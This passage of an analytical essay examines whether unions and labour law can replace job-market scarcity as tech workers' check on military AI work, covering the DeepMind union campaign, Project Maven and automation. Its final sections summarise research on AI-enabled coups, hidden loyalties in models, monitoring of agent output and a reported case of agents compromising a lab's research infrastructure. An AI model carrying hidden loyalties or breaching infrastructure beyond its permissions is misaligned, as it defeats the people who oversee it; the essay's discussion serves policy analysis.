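Better data could overturn this conclusion. Belfield called for figures on the supply of AI specialists, their pay and university enrolments. These would show how scarce specialists are, but not whether managers care about that scarcity. Finding that out would require company records of ethical disputes, including those that never reached the press. The records would need to show what each project was worth, how many people refused to work on it or threatened to quit, and how long it would have taken to replace them. Internal emails would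 help most, because they could show whether executives discussed losing engineers or only press coverage.

Hiring has begun to recover, so a simpler test is already under way. If the job market was the main cause, experienced engineers should start winning more of these disputes, even against executives who have learned how to resist them. To find out, somebody would have to keep counting the protests and, this time, also record their outcomes.

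## Can unions and employment law do what scarcity did?

An engineer who is hard to replace can threaten to leave on her own, but one who is easy to replace needs colleagues who will stop work with her and some reason to believe the company won't fire them all. A union can offer both, which is why Doctorow advises tech workers to join one. Staff at Google DeepMind in London are trying to use a union to stop their employer's military work.

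### How a union changes the bargaining

In the slack job market of the earlier hypothetical example, stopping the $5 million project took 25 refusals, but only 10 of the 40 objectors were willing to refuse, because refusing meant losing $140,000 in pay during a job search.

Suppose the 40 belong to a union, and the law stops the company from firing them for striking. Each striker then loses only her $20,000 monthly salary, while the company still loses $100,000 a month in delayed work for each absent engineer, or $4 million a month in total. After about five and a half weeks, the company has lost the full value of the project. Each striker has lost $25,000, and even the less committed objectors were ready to give up $60,000. So the same people can win in a market where they would have lost badly as individuals.

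This overstates the union's leverage, because the company could move other engineers onto the work. That leverage also depends completely on strikers being protected from firing. Without that protection, each striker risks $140,000 again and most of them keep working. A union of replaceable engineers therefore needs substantial legal protection, which a scarce engineer can mostly do without.

A union also makes it easier to find out whether others would act. In a secret strike ballot, people vote on stopping work, so an objector learns more from the result than from the signatures on a petition. But a union represents everyone, including colleagues who don't mind the contract or support it, so the objectors may lose the vote.

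A union agreement can also outlast a hiring boom. Google could drop its pledge not to build AI for weapons because the pledge was only company policy. A right written into employment contracts is harder to remove, since the employer generally needs the employee's consent to change the contract.

One DeepMind researcher described the aim in much the same terms as the bargaining model. In *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, the researcher told Nolan (2026) that staff had never had very direct power and had relied on "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough" that Google would give them up.

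### The DeepMind campaign

The campaign began in February 2025, when Google dropped the weapons pledge, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report by WIRED. In April 2026, DeepMind employees in the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted 98% in favour of asking Google to recognise the union. (The union's statement dates the vote to May.) Only existing union members took part, although news reports said that DeepMind's workers had voted to unionise. Google correctly replied that its employees as a whole had not voted.

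The organisers want Google to stop supplying AI to the Israeli and American militaries and to restore the weapons pledge. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that they are also asking for an independent ethics body and a right for each employee to refuse work on moral grounds. Some would like a say in Google's internal ethics reviews, or even a seat on Alphabet's board, which the company refused the organisers of the 2018 walkout.

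The Communication Workers Union (CWU) and a second union, Unite, wrote to Google in early May and gave it ten working days to respond. On 19 May, Google refused to recognise them voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service (CWU, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*, 2026). This response postponed any legal process to force recognition, because the two sides then had 20 working days to negotiate and could agree to take longer (Reuters, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026).

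The talks failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for tech workers, said management had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as an "administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had "acted in good faith from the outset" and had listened to employees who opposed a union as well as those who wanted one. On 12 November, the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order an employer to recognise a union.

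Meanwhile, DeepMind staff in several countries were considering "research strikes". They would keep coming to work but avoid doing anything likely to significantly improve Gemini and other core products. This could be hard to punish, because a manager can see that a researcher has missed a deadline but not that she has kept a good idea to herself. For the same reason, the organisers would struggle to show that a research strike was happening.

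Google has resisted the union fairly gently. Staff told Steinhorn that management first argued that unions were undemocratic, but became "timid" about pushing back after Sofia Liguori's resignation and the bad publicity over DeepMind's gag clause. As of 1 December, they expected a ballot soon.

### How the ballot works

The application falls under new rules, which the Central Arbitration Committee's *Statutory Recognition* sets out for applications made from 30 October 2026:

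1. A panel of three has ten working days to decide whether to accept the application. At least 10% of the staff concerned must belong to the union.
2. The employer and the union have 20 working days to agree on which staff the union would represent. If they can't, the panel has ten more to decide.
3. If more than half of those staff are members, the panel can normally recognise the union without a vote. Otherwise it gives ten working days' notice of a ballot and appoints an independent body, which has 20 working days to hold it.
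4. The union wins if most of those who vote support it.

If every stage took its full time, DeepMind's ballot would fall around the end of February 2027. It could easily be later, since the panel can extend most of the deadlines. In May 2025, the CWU applied to represent staff at an Apple shop in Cambridge, and the Central Arbitration Committee did not declare until June 2026 that the union was not entitled to recognition (*Recognition Decision*, 2026).

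The unions would represent 1,200 staff according to Steinhorn, or about 1,000 according to WIRED. With 1,200 staff, they need 120 members for their application to be accepted. They then need only a simple majority of the votes cast. According to the Central Arbitration Committee's *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*, the government abolished a rule in April 2026 that at least 40% of all the staff concerned had to vote in favour. That rule would have required 480 votes. If 601 people vote now, 301 votes are enough.

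The organisers hope more than half the office will vote. A win on a low turnout would have the same legal force, but managers could see that most staff had not backed the union and would probably worry less about a strike.

A union that loses a recognition vote can't apply again for the same group of staff for three years. *Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal* (Kerr, 2026) reports that staff at the games company voted no in November 2026, days after it launched Grand Theft Auto VI.

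The rules do give organisers some protection that Google's activists lacked in 2019. Once the committee accepts an application, the employer may not fire, discipline or threaten anyone to influence the result. If the employer fires a union official for that purpose, the committee can declare the union recognised without a ballot.

On 30 October, unions also gained a legal right to enter workplaces and recruit, and employers that keep refusing can be fined up to £500,000. Three days later, Google agreed to let Prospect, which is not part of the DeepMind campaign, speak to its more than 7,000 British staff in the office and online (Stan 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). The fine is tiny for Google, but access could help unions a lot because the company has closed many of the internal forums where the Maven protest began. Prospect hopes to win a say over pay, flexible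 working and how Google introduces AI at work.

### What Google would have to negotiate

According to staff, Google argues that a union could bargain over working hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts the company takes. This is almost right if the committee imposes recognition, because Google would then have to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays, and anything else it had agreed to discuss. The unions know this, and Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, from an earlier campaign across Google's British offices, asked for bargaining over "Pay, hours & holidays".

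Even on those subjects, Google would have to negotiate but not agree. A court could order it to follow the bargaining procedure, but no court would set its pay rates, let alone cancel a contract with the Pentagon.

But the law allows Google to agree to more. A voluntary agreement can also cover the allocation of work or duties, according to a guide by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), and a right to refuse certain projects would fit under that heading. In exchange for a right to refuse military work, the unions could offer to accept a smaller pay rise, which staff as well paid as DeepMind's might agree to. Granting that right would cost Google much less than giving up the contracts.

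Such a deal could be hard to enforce. Most collective agreements in Britain are binding "in honour only", so neither side can sue over them. If Google promised an ethics body and then ignored it, the union's main remedy would be to strike. A right to refuse, however, could become part of each employee's contract, and she could then go to court over it herself.

Of the staff's demands, an individual right to refuse work would be the easiest for them to enforce, but it would put the least pressure on Google. Microsoft let employees ask to move off military projects in 2018, and the work went ahead without them. The right would stop a project only if more people used it than the company could replace.

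Recognition would also entitle the unions to information they need for bargaining. That information probably wouldn't reveal much about secret military contracts if the unions bargained only over pay, hours and holidays.

### When a British strike is lawful

A union that calls a strike is normally asking workers to break their employment contracts, and their employer could sue the union for that. Parliament protects unions from such lawsuits if they hold a proper ballot and the strike is over a "trade dispute". A 1992 act defines this as a dispute between workers and their own employer that is "wholly or mainly" about subjects such as pay, working conditions, dismissals or how work is divided between workers. The law also protects employees against being fired for joining a lawful strike.

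The closest precedent is *BBC v Hearn*, a 1977 case about BBC technicians who planned to stop the broadcast of the FA Cup final from reaching South Africa, in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute, because the technicians were not in conflict with the BBC over their own terms of employment. But one of the judges, Lord Denning, suggested that they could have asked for a contract term that let them refuse to work on broadcasts to South Africa. If the BBC had said no, a strike over that term might have been lawful.

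DeepMind's organisers are asking for something very similar, but Denning's suggestion may not help them. In a shipping case a few years later, Lord Cross said a union could not turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment terms just by asking the employer to write its demand into the contracts. Parliament also narrowed the definition in 1982 by adding the words "wholly or mainly". The organisers have said publicly that they want to end the military contracts, so Google's lawyers could argue that any strike was mainly about that.

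| Demand | Must Google negotiate if the committee imposes recognition? | Could staff lawfully strike over it? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher pay | Yes | Yes |
| A right to refuse projects | No | Possibly |
| An independent ethics body | No | Doubtful |
| An end to military contracts | No | Probably not |

Research strikes raise another problem because an employer doesn't have to accept partial work. If researchers said they would do routine work but nothing to improve Gemini, Google could probably refuse the routine work and stop their pay.

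### Weaker protection in the United States

Most of Google's staff work under American law, which protects a wide range of people but a narrower range of causes. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 covers joint action for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not the workers have a union. In 1962, the Supreme Court applied it to seven non-union workers who had walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop. The Google walkout over sexual harassment fits this law well.

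A protest against a product fits US labor law's protections much less well, because a protected protest must have some connection with the protesters' own interests as employees. The Supreme Court interpreted this requirement broadly in 1978, when it protected a union newsletter that discussed the minimum wage, but it warned that some causes would be too remote to qualify. Engineers who object to selling software to an immigration agency are mainly trying to protect strangers. Microsoft's HoloLens engineers might have had a better case, since they complained that the company had turned their own jobs into weapons work without asking them.

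An American union can force an employer to negotiate over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment". In 1964, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the duty to negotiate did not cover decisions at the "core of entrepreneurial control", and the Supreme Court later ruled that a company need not bargain over whether to close part of its business. The choice of customers almost certainly belongs in the same category, so an employer could refuse to discuss military contracts if a union raised them.

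The law also protects fewer forms of protest than scarcity did. Workers who stay on the job but refuse particular tasks generally have no protection, and neither do those who occupy the employer's property. A full strike is safer, but the company can usually hire permanent replacements for people who strike over their terms of employment. Strikers keep a claim to later vacancies, but this is of little use if the company has stopped hiring.

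In the invented example, a striker who might permanently lose her place again risks a job search that would cost her $140,000, and 30 of the 40 objectors would rather keep working. Organised American staff would therefore still depend on being scarce in the job market much more than organised British staff would.

The complaints of fired Google employees have not established which kinds of protest the law protects. In 2021, lawyers for the National Labor Relations Board widened their case over the 2019 firings to include three people who had campaigned against work for the immigration agencies. Google settled privately with the workers in 2022, so the board never had to decide whether the act covered that kind of protest.

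Staff whom Google fired after the 2024 sit-ins also complained to the board, and argued that their protest was about their working conditions. They had to argue this because the act doesn't protect opposition to a war. Courts have also treated sit-ins as unprotected since 1939, which was a further problem for those who had occupied offices. Workers who win such a case normally get back their jobs and lost pay, but the board cannot fine the company. For most of 2025, the board couldn't decide cases because President Trump had fired one of its members and left it with too few to act.

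### Conscience as a legal defence

Neither Britain nor the United States gives employees a general right to refuse work they think is immoral. Parliament has created exceptions for particular jobs. British doctors and nurses, for example, have been able to refuse to take part in most abortions since 1967, but software workers have no similar right.

British equality law protects serious philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones, and pacifism could well qualify. But the law protects against discrimination, and an employer can defend a rule that applies to everyone if it has a good enough reason. Lillian Ladele, a registrar in London, refused to conduct civil partnership ceremonies for same-sex couples because of her Christian faith. She lost her case in the Court of Appeal in 2009, although her council could have assigned the ceremonies to colleagues.

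American employers must accommodate religious objections unless doing so would substantially burden the business. A Quaker engineer at Google could reasonably ask to move off a weapons project, since a company that size has plenty of other work. The protection can also cover moral beliefs held as strongly as religious ones, but not political opinions, so a colleague who thinks one particular war is wrong would have a weaker claim.

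Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, refused weapons work and quit his job at an Indiana factory after it moved him to a department that made tank turrets. In 1981, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the state could not deny him unemployment benefits. The ruling reduced the financial cost of quitting, but it didn't give him a right to stay at the factory and do other work.

German law goes further. In 1989, the Federal Labour Court heard a case about doctors at a drug company who had refused to help develop an anti-vomiting drug because armies might use it in a nuclear war. The court held that an employer must consider an employee's conscience when assigning work, but can still dismiss her if it has no other work for her. This would be fairly strong protection at a large AI company. Like the right that DeepMind's organisers want, though, it would protect the objector without stopping the project.

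Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report wrongdoing. They offer little to someone whose employer is doing something legal that she finds wrong.

### Organising after the layoffs

Staff have to build a union before it can do any of this, and a slack job market could make that harder or easier. At Google in Britain, the layoffs seem to have helped. The unions started their earlier campaign for recognition there after the mass layoffs of 2023, according to Unite the Union's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched*. The Communication Workers Union's *Google Workers* says those layoffs increased interest in unions throughout the company. Unions have an obvious reason to say so, but the timing supports their claim.

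Only about 3.7% of Americans in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, according to government figures that Steinhorn cites. In *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), Cella Sum and colleagues interviewed 44 people who were organising tech workers in the United States, from engineers to gig workers. They found that unstable and fragmented work gave people a reason to organise but also made organising harder. The interviews can show how people organise in these conditions, but not how often they manage to, because they leave out people who never tried.

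In *Recoding Power* (2022), the political scientist Sidney Rothstein compares how tech workers in the United States and Germany responded to mass layoffs. German employees have far more legal help, including elected works councils that management must consult about large job cuts. Rothstein argues that such institutions don't produce resistance by themselves. Managers tended to present layoffs as forced by the market, and workers built power when they found ways to challenge that claim. If this is right, workers can organise even in a slack labour market, though good labour law doesn't guarantee that they will.

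The Alphabet Workers Union shows that people worried about their own jobs are likely to ask for job protections. The union is open to contractors as well as employees, but it has never won an election covering Google's American staff, so the company has no duty to bargain with it. In July 2026, its members rallied for job protections, and their petition gathered 4,500 signatures, close to the number on the 2018 letter against Maven. The 2026 letter at Google against classified military work got about a thousand.

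Job security could eventually protect employees who raise ethical objections too, because managers could no longer use layoffs to get rid of critics. But winning an election did little for one group of contractors in the union. In April 2023, a team that worked on YouTube Music through the outsourcing company Cognizant voted 41 to 0 to unionise. Google denied that it was their employer and refused to bargain, even after the labour board ruled against it. The team lost their jobs in February 2024, when the contract ended.

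DeepMind's researchers are in a much stronger position than those contractors because Google is already struggling to keep them. That makes their campaign a poor test of whether a union can replace scarcity. If they win a right to refuse military work, it may be because they organised, or because Google was afraid of losing them anyway. A similar win by ordinary engineers, whom Google could replace within weeks, would be far better evidence for Doctorow's advice.

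## Where does worker power fail as a check on companies?

Google's staff won their dispute over Project Maven, but the Pentagon continued the project. In 2026 American forces reportedly used Maven's software in a war against Iran and to capture the president of Venezuela (Kraus 2026, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book about the project). Every branch of the American military now uses the software, and NATO bought its own version in 2025. Employees with plenty of leverage over their employer can therefore still fail to prevent what they object to.

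### When another company takes the work

In the earlier invented example, eight refusals were enough to make a company drop a $5 million project. If the customer signs with a rival three months later, the refusals have only delayed the work by three months and perhaps left the customer with a worse product.

The Maven team was using Google's algorithms in Afghanistan and kept using them after Google's contract ended in 2019, with another company maintaining them. Other firms also took on work for Maven or closely related to it. Engadget's *Palmer Luckey's firm wins Pentagon drone AI contract* (2019) covers Anduril's share, and Data Center Dynamics' *Amazon and Microsoft picked up $50m in US military drone surveillance contracts* gives the figures for those two companies.

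| Company | Work | When |
|---|---|---|
| A startup that Apple later bought | Maintaining Google's algorithms | 2019 to early 2020 |
| Anduril | A Maven contract | Reported in March 2019 |
| Microsoft | $30 million in subcontracts to help identify objects in aerial footage | From 2019 |
| Amazon | $20 million in similar subcontracts | From 2020 |
| Palantir | Software for combining and displaying Maven's data, including a $91.2 million contract | Prototype from 2018, contract from 2020 to 2022 |

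Microsoft and Amazon had Project Maven subcontracts through ECS Federal, the same contractor Google had worked through, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft, Amazon Win Project Maven Contracts*. Jack Poulson, who had resigned from Google over its Chinese search engine, found the subcontracts in public records. He doubted that Palantir had simply replaced Google, the impression given by headlines such as The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019). Palantir also did a different job, building the platform on which officers view objects detected by tools like Google's.

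Losing Google did cause problems for the Pentagon. Apple ended the startup's work on Maven soon after buying it (Wingfield and Gold, *Apple Ends AI Startup's Work on 'Project Maven' After Acquisition*), so the team had to find another replacement within about a year. The work of another contractor, Rebellion Defense, was reportedly a failure (Poulson, 2023, *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*).

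One member of the Maven team blamed Google's resistance for the deaths of ten Afghan civilians in an American drone strike during the withdrawal from Kabul. He argued that they would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone cameras sooner. His claim is hard to establish, since Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time, but it suggests that people inside the project thought the protest had slowed them down.

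A delay is most useful if somebody uses it to make rules. Google's pledge lasted less than seven years, and Manson found that after more than a decade of effort at the United Nations, countries had not even agreed on what "autonomy" means in a weapon.

Staff could block a job only by getting every capable supplier to refuse it. An illustration in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) shows six big tech companies with defence contracts: Meta, xAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. Suppose staff at each company had an 80% chance of getting it to turn down a particular job. If the outcomes were independent, there would be only about a 26% chance that all six would refuse. The real figure could be higher, because one refusal may encourage others, or lower, because the last company willing to do the work can charge more for it.

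### When the objectors leave

Hirschman worried that the people who care most about public schools are the first to leave them, and the same worry applies to companies. Imagine a company of 1,000 people, 100 of whom object to military work. Each year, 20% of the objectors and 10% of everyone else leave, and 5% of all replacements are objectors. After five years, the company has only about 51 objectors, even though nobody has changed their mind.

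The few employees who resigned in protest over Maven can't have changed the balance of opinion at Google much. Years of ordinary turnover could have changed it far more, especially if people who dislike military work stopped applying.

Military projects can also attract applicants with very different views. According to Kraus, when the Pentagon's Maven team asked one applicant why they wanted the job, the applicant answered, "I want to reduce the non-American population". The team reportedly celebrated the answer and offered the applicant a job. This example comes from a military team rather than a tech company, but it shows how far a group's views can drift once people with doubts stay away.

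An employee who objects but stays instead of resigning can find out which projects are coming, warn colleagues, refuse particular tasks and vote in a union ballot. She also keeps her job from going to someone who would do whatever the company asked. The Google engineers who refused to build the air gap could inspire colleagues because they still worked there.

On the other hand, an employee who objects to a project but stays is still helping the company. At a lab with one main model, her work probably helps that project too. It is also easy for her to keep saving her influence for a more important dispute, particularly when more of her stock vests every few months.

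Workers can still have influence after they leave a company. Poulson has probably done more from outside Google to expose military contracts than he could have as an employee. In These Times reports that many tech workers fired for dissent are still organising with the movement years later.

An objecting employee's choice between leaving and staying depends largely on whether her skills or her position give her more influence. A researcher with rare skills and no say in decisions hurts the company most by leaving. If the company could replace an engineer in a month but her colleagues trust her, she can probably do more by staying.

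Objectors who leave can also strengthen a more scrupulous company by joining it, as Kalinowski may have done by moving from OpenAI to Anthropic. But a customer needs only one willing supplier, and a company that most objectors have left suits that customer well because few employees remain to object.

### What staff don't know

Hossam Nasr, the Microsoft engineer who later organised the Redmond vigil, told In These Times he had not known that his work on Azure was helping the Israeli military. An engineer who improves a storage system improves it for both hospitals and armies, and she cannot see from her daily work which customers are using it.

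Reading the contract may not show workers which project it serves either. Microsoft's and Amazon's subcontracts didn't mention Maven, according to Silicon UK, and reporters linked the companies to the project only because other subcontracts under the same deals mentioned it. The Pentagon has kept Maven's budget classified, and it began exempting the project from freedom of information requests not long after the Google protest. If it did so because of the protest, then the protest made the next one harder to organise.

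Organising is even harder when the work is classified, because only employees with a security clearance know what the customer is doing, and they could go to prison for telling colleagues.

Secrets about a company's project often come out after it has signed the contract and done much of the work, when the project is hardest to stop. Poulson uncovered secrets through procurement records, and Manson did so by interviewing hundreds of people.

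Staff who don't know how their work is used can still object to a whole category of it. The Google employees who asked Pichai in April 2026 to reject all classified AI work didn't need to know what any particular agency was doing. But such a demand also rules out harmless uses, so colleagues who would oppose autonomous weapons may not support it.

In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) proposes designing tools together with AI workers to help them think about how their work affects global politics. This could help engineers who have never considered the question, but it would do less for those who already have and can't find out who the customer is.

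### What staff want

In These Times acknowledges that the employees who protest are a small fraction of the tech workforce. Most of their colleagues either don't mind the work or don't object strongly enough to take a risk, and many own shares in the company.

Owning company stock probably influences employees much more in some ethical disputes than in others. Suppose an engineer holds $1 million of her employer's shares. A military contract that raises the share price by 0.5% makes her $5,000, which is unlikely to change her mind about the contract. But if the company delayed its next AI model by a year for safety reasons and its shares fell by 30%, she would lose $300,000. So staff are probably least reliable as a check when restraint would slow the whole company down.

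Some of the restraints proposed for frontier labs could cost their employees money. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for coordination on the pace of frontier AI development, according to the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Nobody knows whether Anthropic's staff would support a slowdown that cost them a large part of their savings. The OpenAI staff who forced Altman's return in 2023 also had a lucrative share sale to protect.

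Workers can also have moral reasons not to refuse. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven, gave some of its suppliers a book about the rescue of Yazidi women whom ISIS had abducted, because he believed better intelligence might have made an American rescue possible. An engineer who agreed could think it wrong to refuse.

Still, employees can be a useful check on a company even if their motives aren't pure, just as competitors restrain it because they want its customers. Employees are useful as long as they resist harmful projects more often than harmless ones. But they can't be the only safeguard, because they may use the same power to remove another one, as OpenAI's staff did.

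### Should employees have this power?

Critics say that defence and foreign policy belong to governments, which voters can remove. Google's engineers are much richer than most voters and don't represent them well. If the engineers are wrong, most of the harm also falls on other people. If Maven really could have prevented the Kabul strike, the delay harmed Afghan civilians. General Chris Donahue, who expanded the use of Maven to support Ukraine, thinks a country may not have much choice about automating war: "Your adversaries are going to choose for you that you have to do this."

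A common answer is that refusing to take part is different from deciding for everyone else. A doctor who won't perform abortions hasn't banned them, and an engineer who won't work on drones leaves the government free to hire someone who will. The government can also build the software itself or ask the legislature for new powers. A state that could make any civilian work on any weapon would be less democratic than one that let them refuse.

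This defence is strongest when refusal has little effect. An engineer who refuses work that ten colleagues would happily take on decides only how she spends her own time. But if only 200 people can do the work and all of them refuse, they have in effect made policy. Most campaigns also ask for more than a right to opt out. They want the company to turn down work that some of its employees would gladly do. An individual right to refuse therefore needs much less justification than a campaign to cancel a contract.

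Reis argues that governments depend on powerful companies to compete with one another, so they have an incentive to remove restraints on those companies. Government rules are therefore unlikely to be enough, and Reis thinks people inside the companies should apply pressure too. The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic fits this argument well, because the government was trying to remove the company's limits.

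Even if governments are poor guardians, engineers may not be better ones. Reis calls AI workers "actors of geopolitics" and describes them as relatively privileged, which makes it more important to ask who can hold them to account.

The critics' argument is also weaker when the customer is a foreign government. Israel's government is accountable to Israeli voters, but not to Americans at Google or to most of the Palestinians whose phone calls its army stored on Microsoft's servers. Elections don't settle everything at home either, because a contract for "all lawful uses" covers anything the legislature hasn't yet forbidden, and AI is changing faster than most surveillance law.

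Employees seem to have the strongest case when they personally refuse to do work, demand to know what they are building, or insist that a company follow its own published rules. They have a weaker claim to settle a question that divides the public. That claim is weaker still when nobody else could do the work, which is also when they have the most power.

### When AI does the work

So far, companies have needed many people to carry out their executives' decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need is a large part of why economies, cultures and states serve human interests at all. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, boycotting or striking. They also steer them without trying, because the systems only work if enough people are willing to do the work. If AI can do the work instead, a harmful industry can easily find competent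 labour, and unions lose their leverage.

Firms may find this hard to resist even if their managers have doubts, since a company that insists on close human oversight could lose out to competitors that don't. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people and firms to stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace, which would speed up the change.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies similar reasoning to the seizure of power. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, some of whom may refuse an order that is illegal or wrong. A leader with AI systems loyal only to him would not need their cooperation. Opponents could still strike, but AI could do the strikers' jobs.

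In one of Forethought's scenarios, a leading lab builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to have further ethical limits, but management convinces the company that these would hurt productivity. The system that takes over the engineers' work won't raise their objection again. Later, an executive could have the system build hidden loyalties into the next generation of models, and no employee would be in a position to notice.

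Both arguments are about AI much more capable than what existed in early 2025. They may also overrate the check we would lose. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies completely dependent on human labour still took away people's rights and committed genocide. Rulers got the cooperation they needed through pay, fear or belief. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress, which voters losing their jobs might well interrupt.

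Automation would make it harder for staff to stop a project by refusing to work on it. Suppose a company has 200 people with the right skills for a project that needs 40 of them. The objectors can stop it if 161 refuse, because only 39 are then left. If AI reduces the team to eight, 193 have to refuse. If the project needs no staff at all, they can't stop it by refusing.

### How much do labs still need people?

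AI labs are the best place to look, because their staff still have more leverage than most tech workers and use AI more heavily. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported results for the company's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks largely on their own. The agents finished 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some of the improvement may have come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks for the agents.

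AI agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model for its users (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). An engineer who mostly watches training runs may therefore have very little leverage, though one who writes inference code still has some.

Anthropic instead measures the share of its research and development in which its model Claude does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. But none of the measured work was fully autonomous, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude rated the work itself, so the exact percentages depend partly on its judgment.

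People still make most of the important choices. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) described people setting research priorities, judging which ideas to pursue and deciding whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what AI agents wrote. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

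Agents are mostly taking over the work of lower-level staff, who are more likely to object than the executives and senior researchers who set priorities and decide on releases. Those leaders would keep their jobs in any case.

Some of the remaining workers could gain leverage for a while. By October, the average OpenAI researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays a day. If a researcher leaves and nobody else knows how to direct her agents' work, the company loses more than one person's output. Doctorow's prediction in Communications of the ACM that "code reviewers never tell their bosses to go to hell" may therefore be wrong about reviewers with rare judgment, though it could easily be right about the rest.

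OpenAI's staff don't seem to think most of their colleagues are irreplaceable. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Interviewees still complained about the agents' poor research judgment. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce important insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

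Automation also makes it harder for staff to know what their company is doing. Each week Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of its agents' completed work for further checks, and passes only the 50 or so most urgent to a person. When employees did all the work themselves, any of them might notice something wrong and object, but now they may never see most of the work.

### Could AI systems refuse instead?

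If companies no longer need workers who might refuse to help with a coup, they could build AI systems that would refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers put rules against helping with coups in their model specifications, which set out how models should behave, and in their contracts with governments. The rules would require AI systems to follow the law, and those that do AI research to refuse to help anyone get round security or hide loyalties in a new model. Independent groups would test whether the systems obeyed these rules and check them for secret loyalties.

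Such a rule is hard to write well. In a constitutional crisis, the courts and the president may disagree about what the law is, and the AI may not know enough to judge. A leader could use another AI to write a convincing legal excuse. Military commanders may not want a weapon that second-guesses them. Forethought notes that today's military systems only follow instructions, while their human operators are responsible for obeying the law. In a war, governments might deploy systems without these safeguards because the safeguards seem too slow.

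An AI that refused only unlawful orders would also not have helped in most of the disputes described so far. Maven and the contracts with the immigration agencies were legal, and employees objected because they thought the work was wrong. Developers could let a model refuse on broader moral grounds, but then the company would be choosing the moral views of the system meant to check it. People who dislike unelected engineers deciding defence policy would probably also object, even more strongly, to software deciding it.

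Refusal by AI would be less varied too. With 500 engineers who each decide for themselves, a manager has to win over enough of them to go ahead. Copies of one model will mostly respond the same way, so anyone who finds a way to persuade or retrain one can use it on all of them. Developers also can't be sure that their systems will follow the rules in the first place. In July 2026 OpenAI found that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused part of its training for two weeks.

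Other proposals rely on outsiders. Anthropic plans to place independent evaluators inside the company, with access similar to that of its internal risk teams. They could notice what employees no longer see, but they would need the company's permission to talk about it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates this dependence. METR, which evaluates AI systems, was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

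Forethought also wants governments to buy military AI from several independent suppliers, so that no one company could take control of an army through its software. This is a sensible precaution against a coup, but it would make it easier for governments to replace a supplier whose staff or AI refused an order.

Many of these safeguards would limit the executives and officials who have to approve them. Lab employees could demand the safeguards while their companies still need people, but in 2026 their campaigns concentrated on military contracts.
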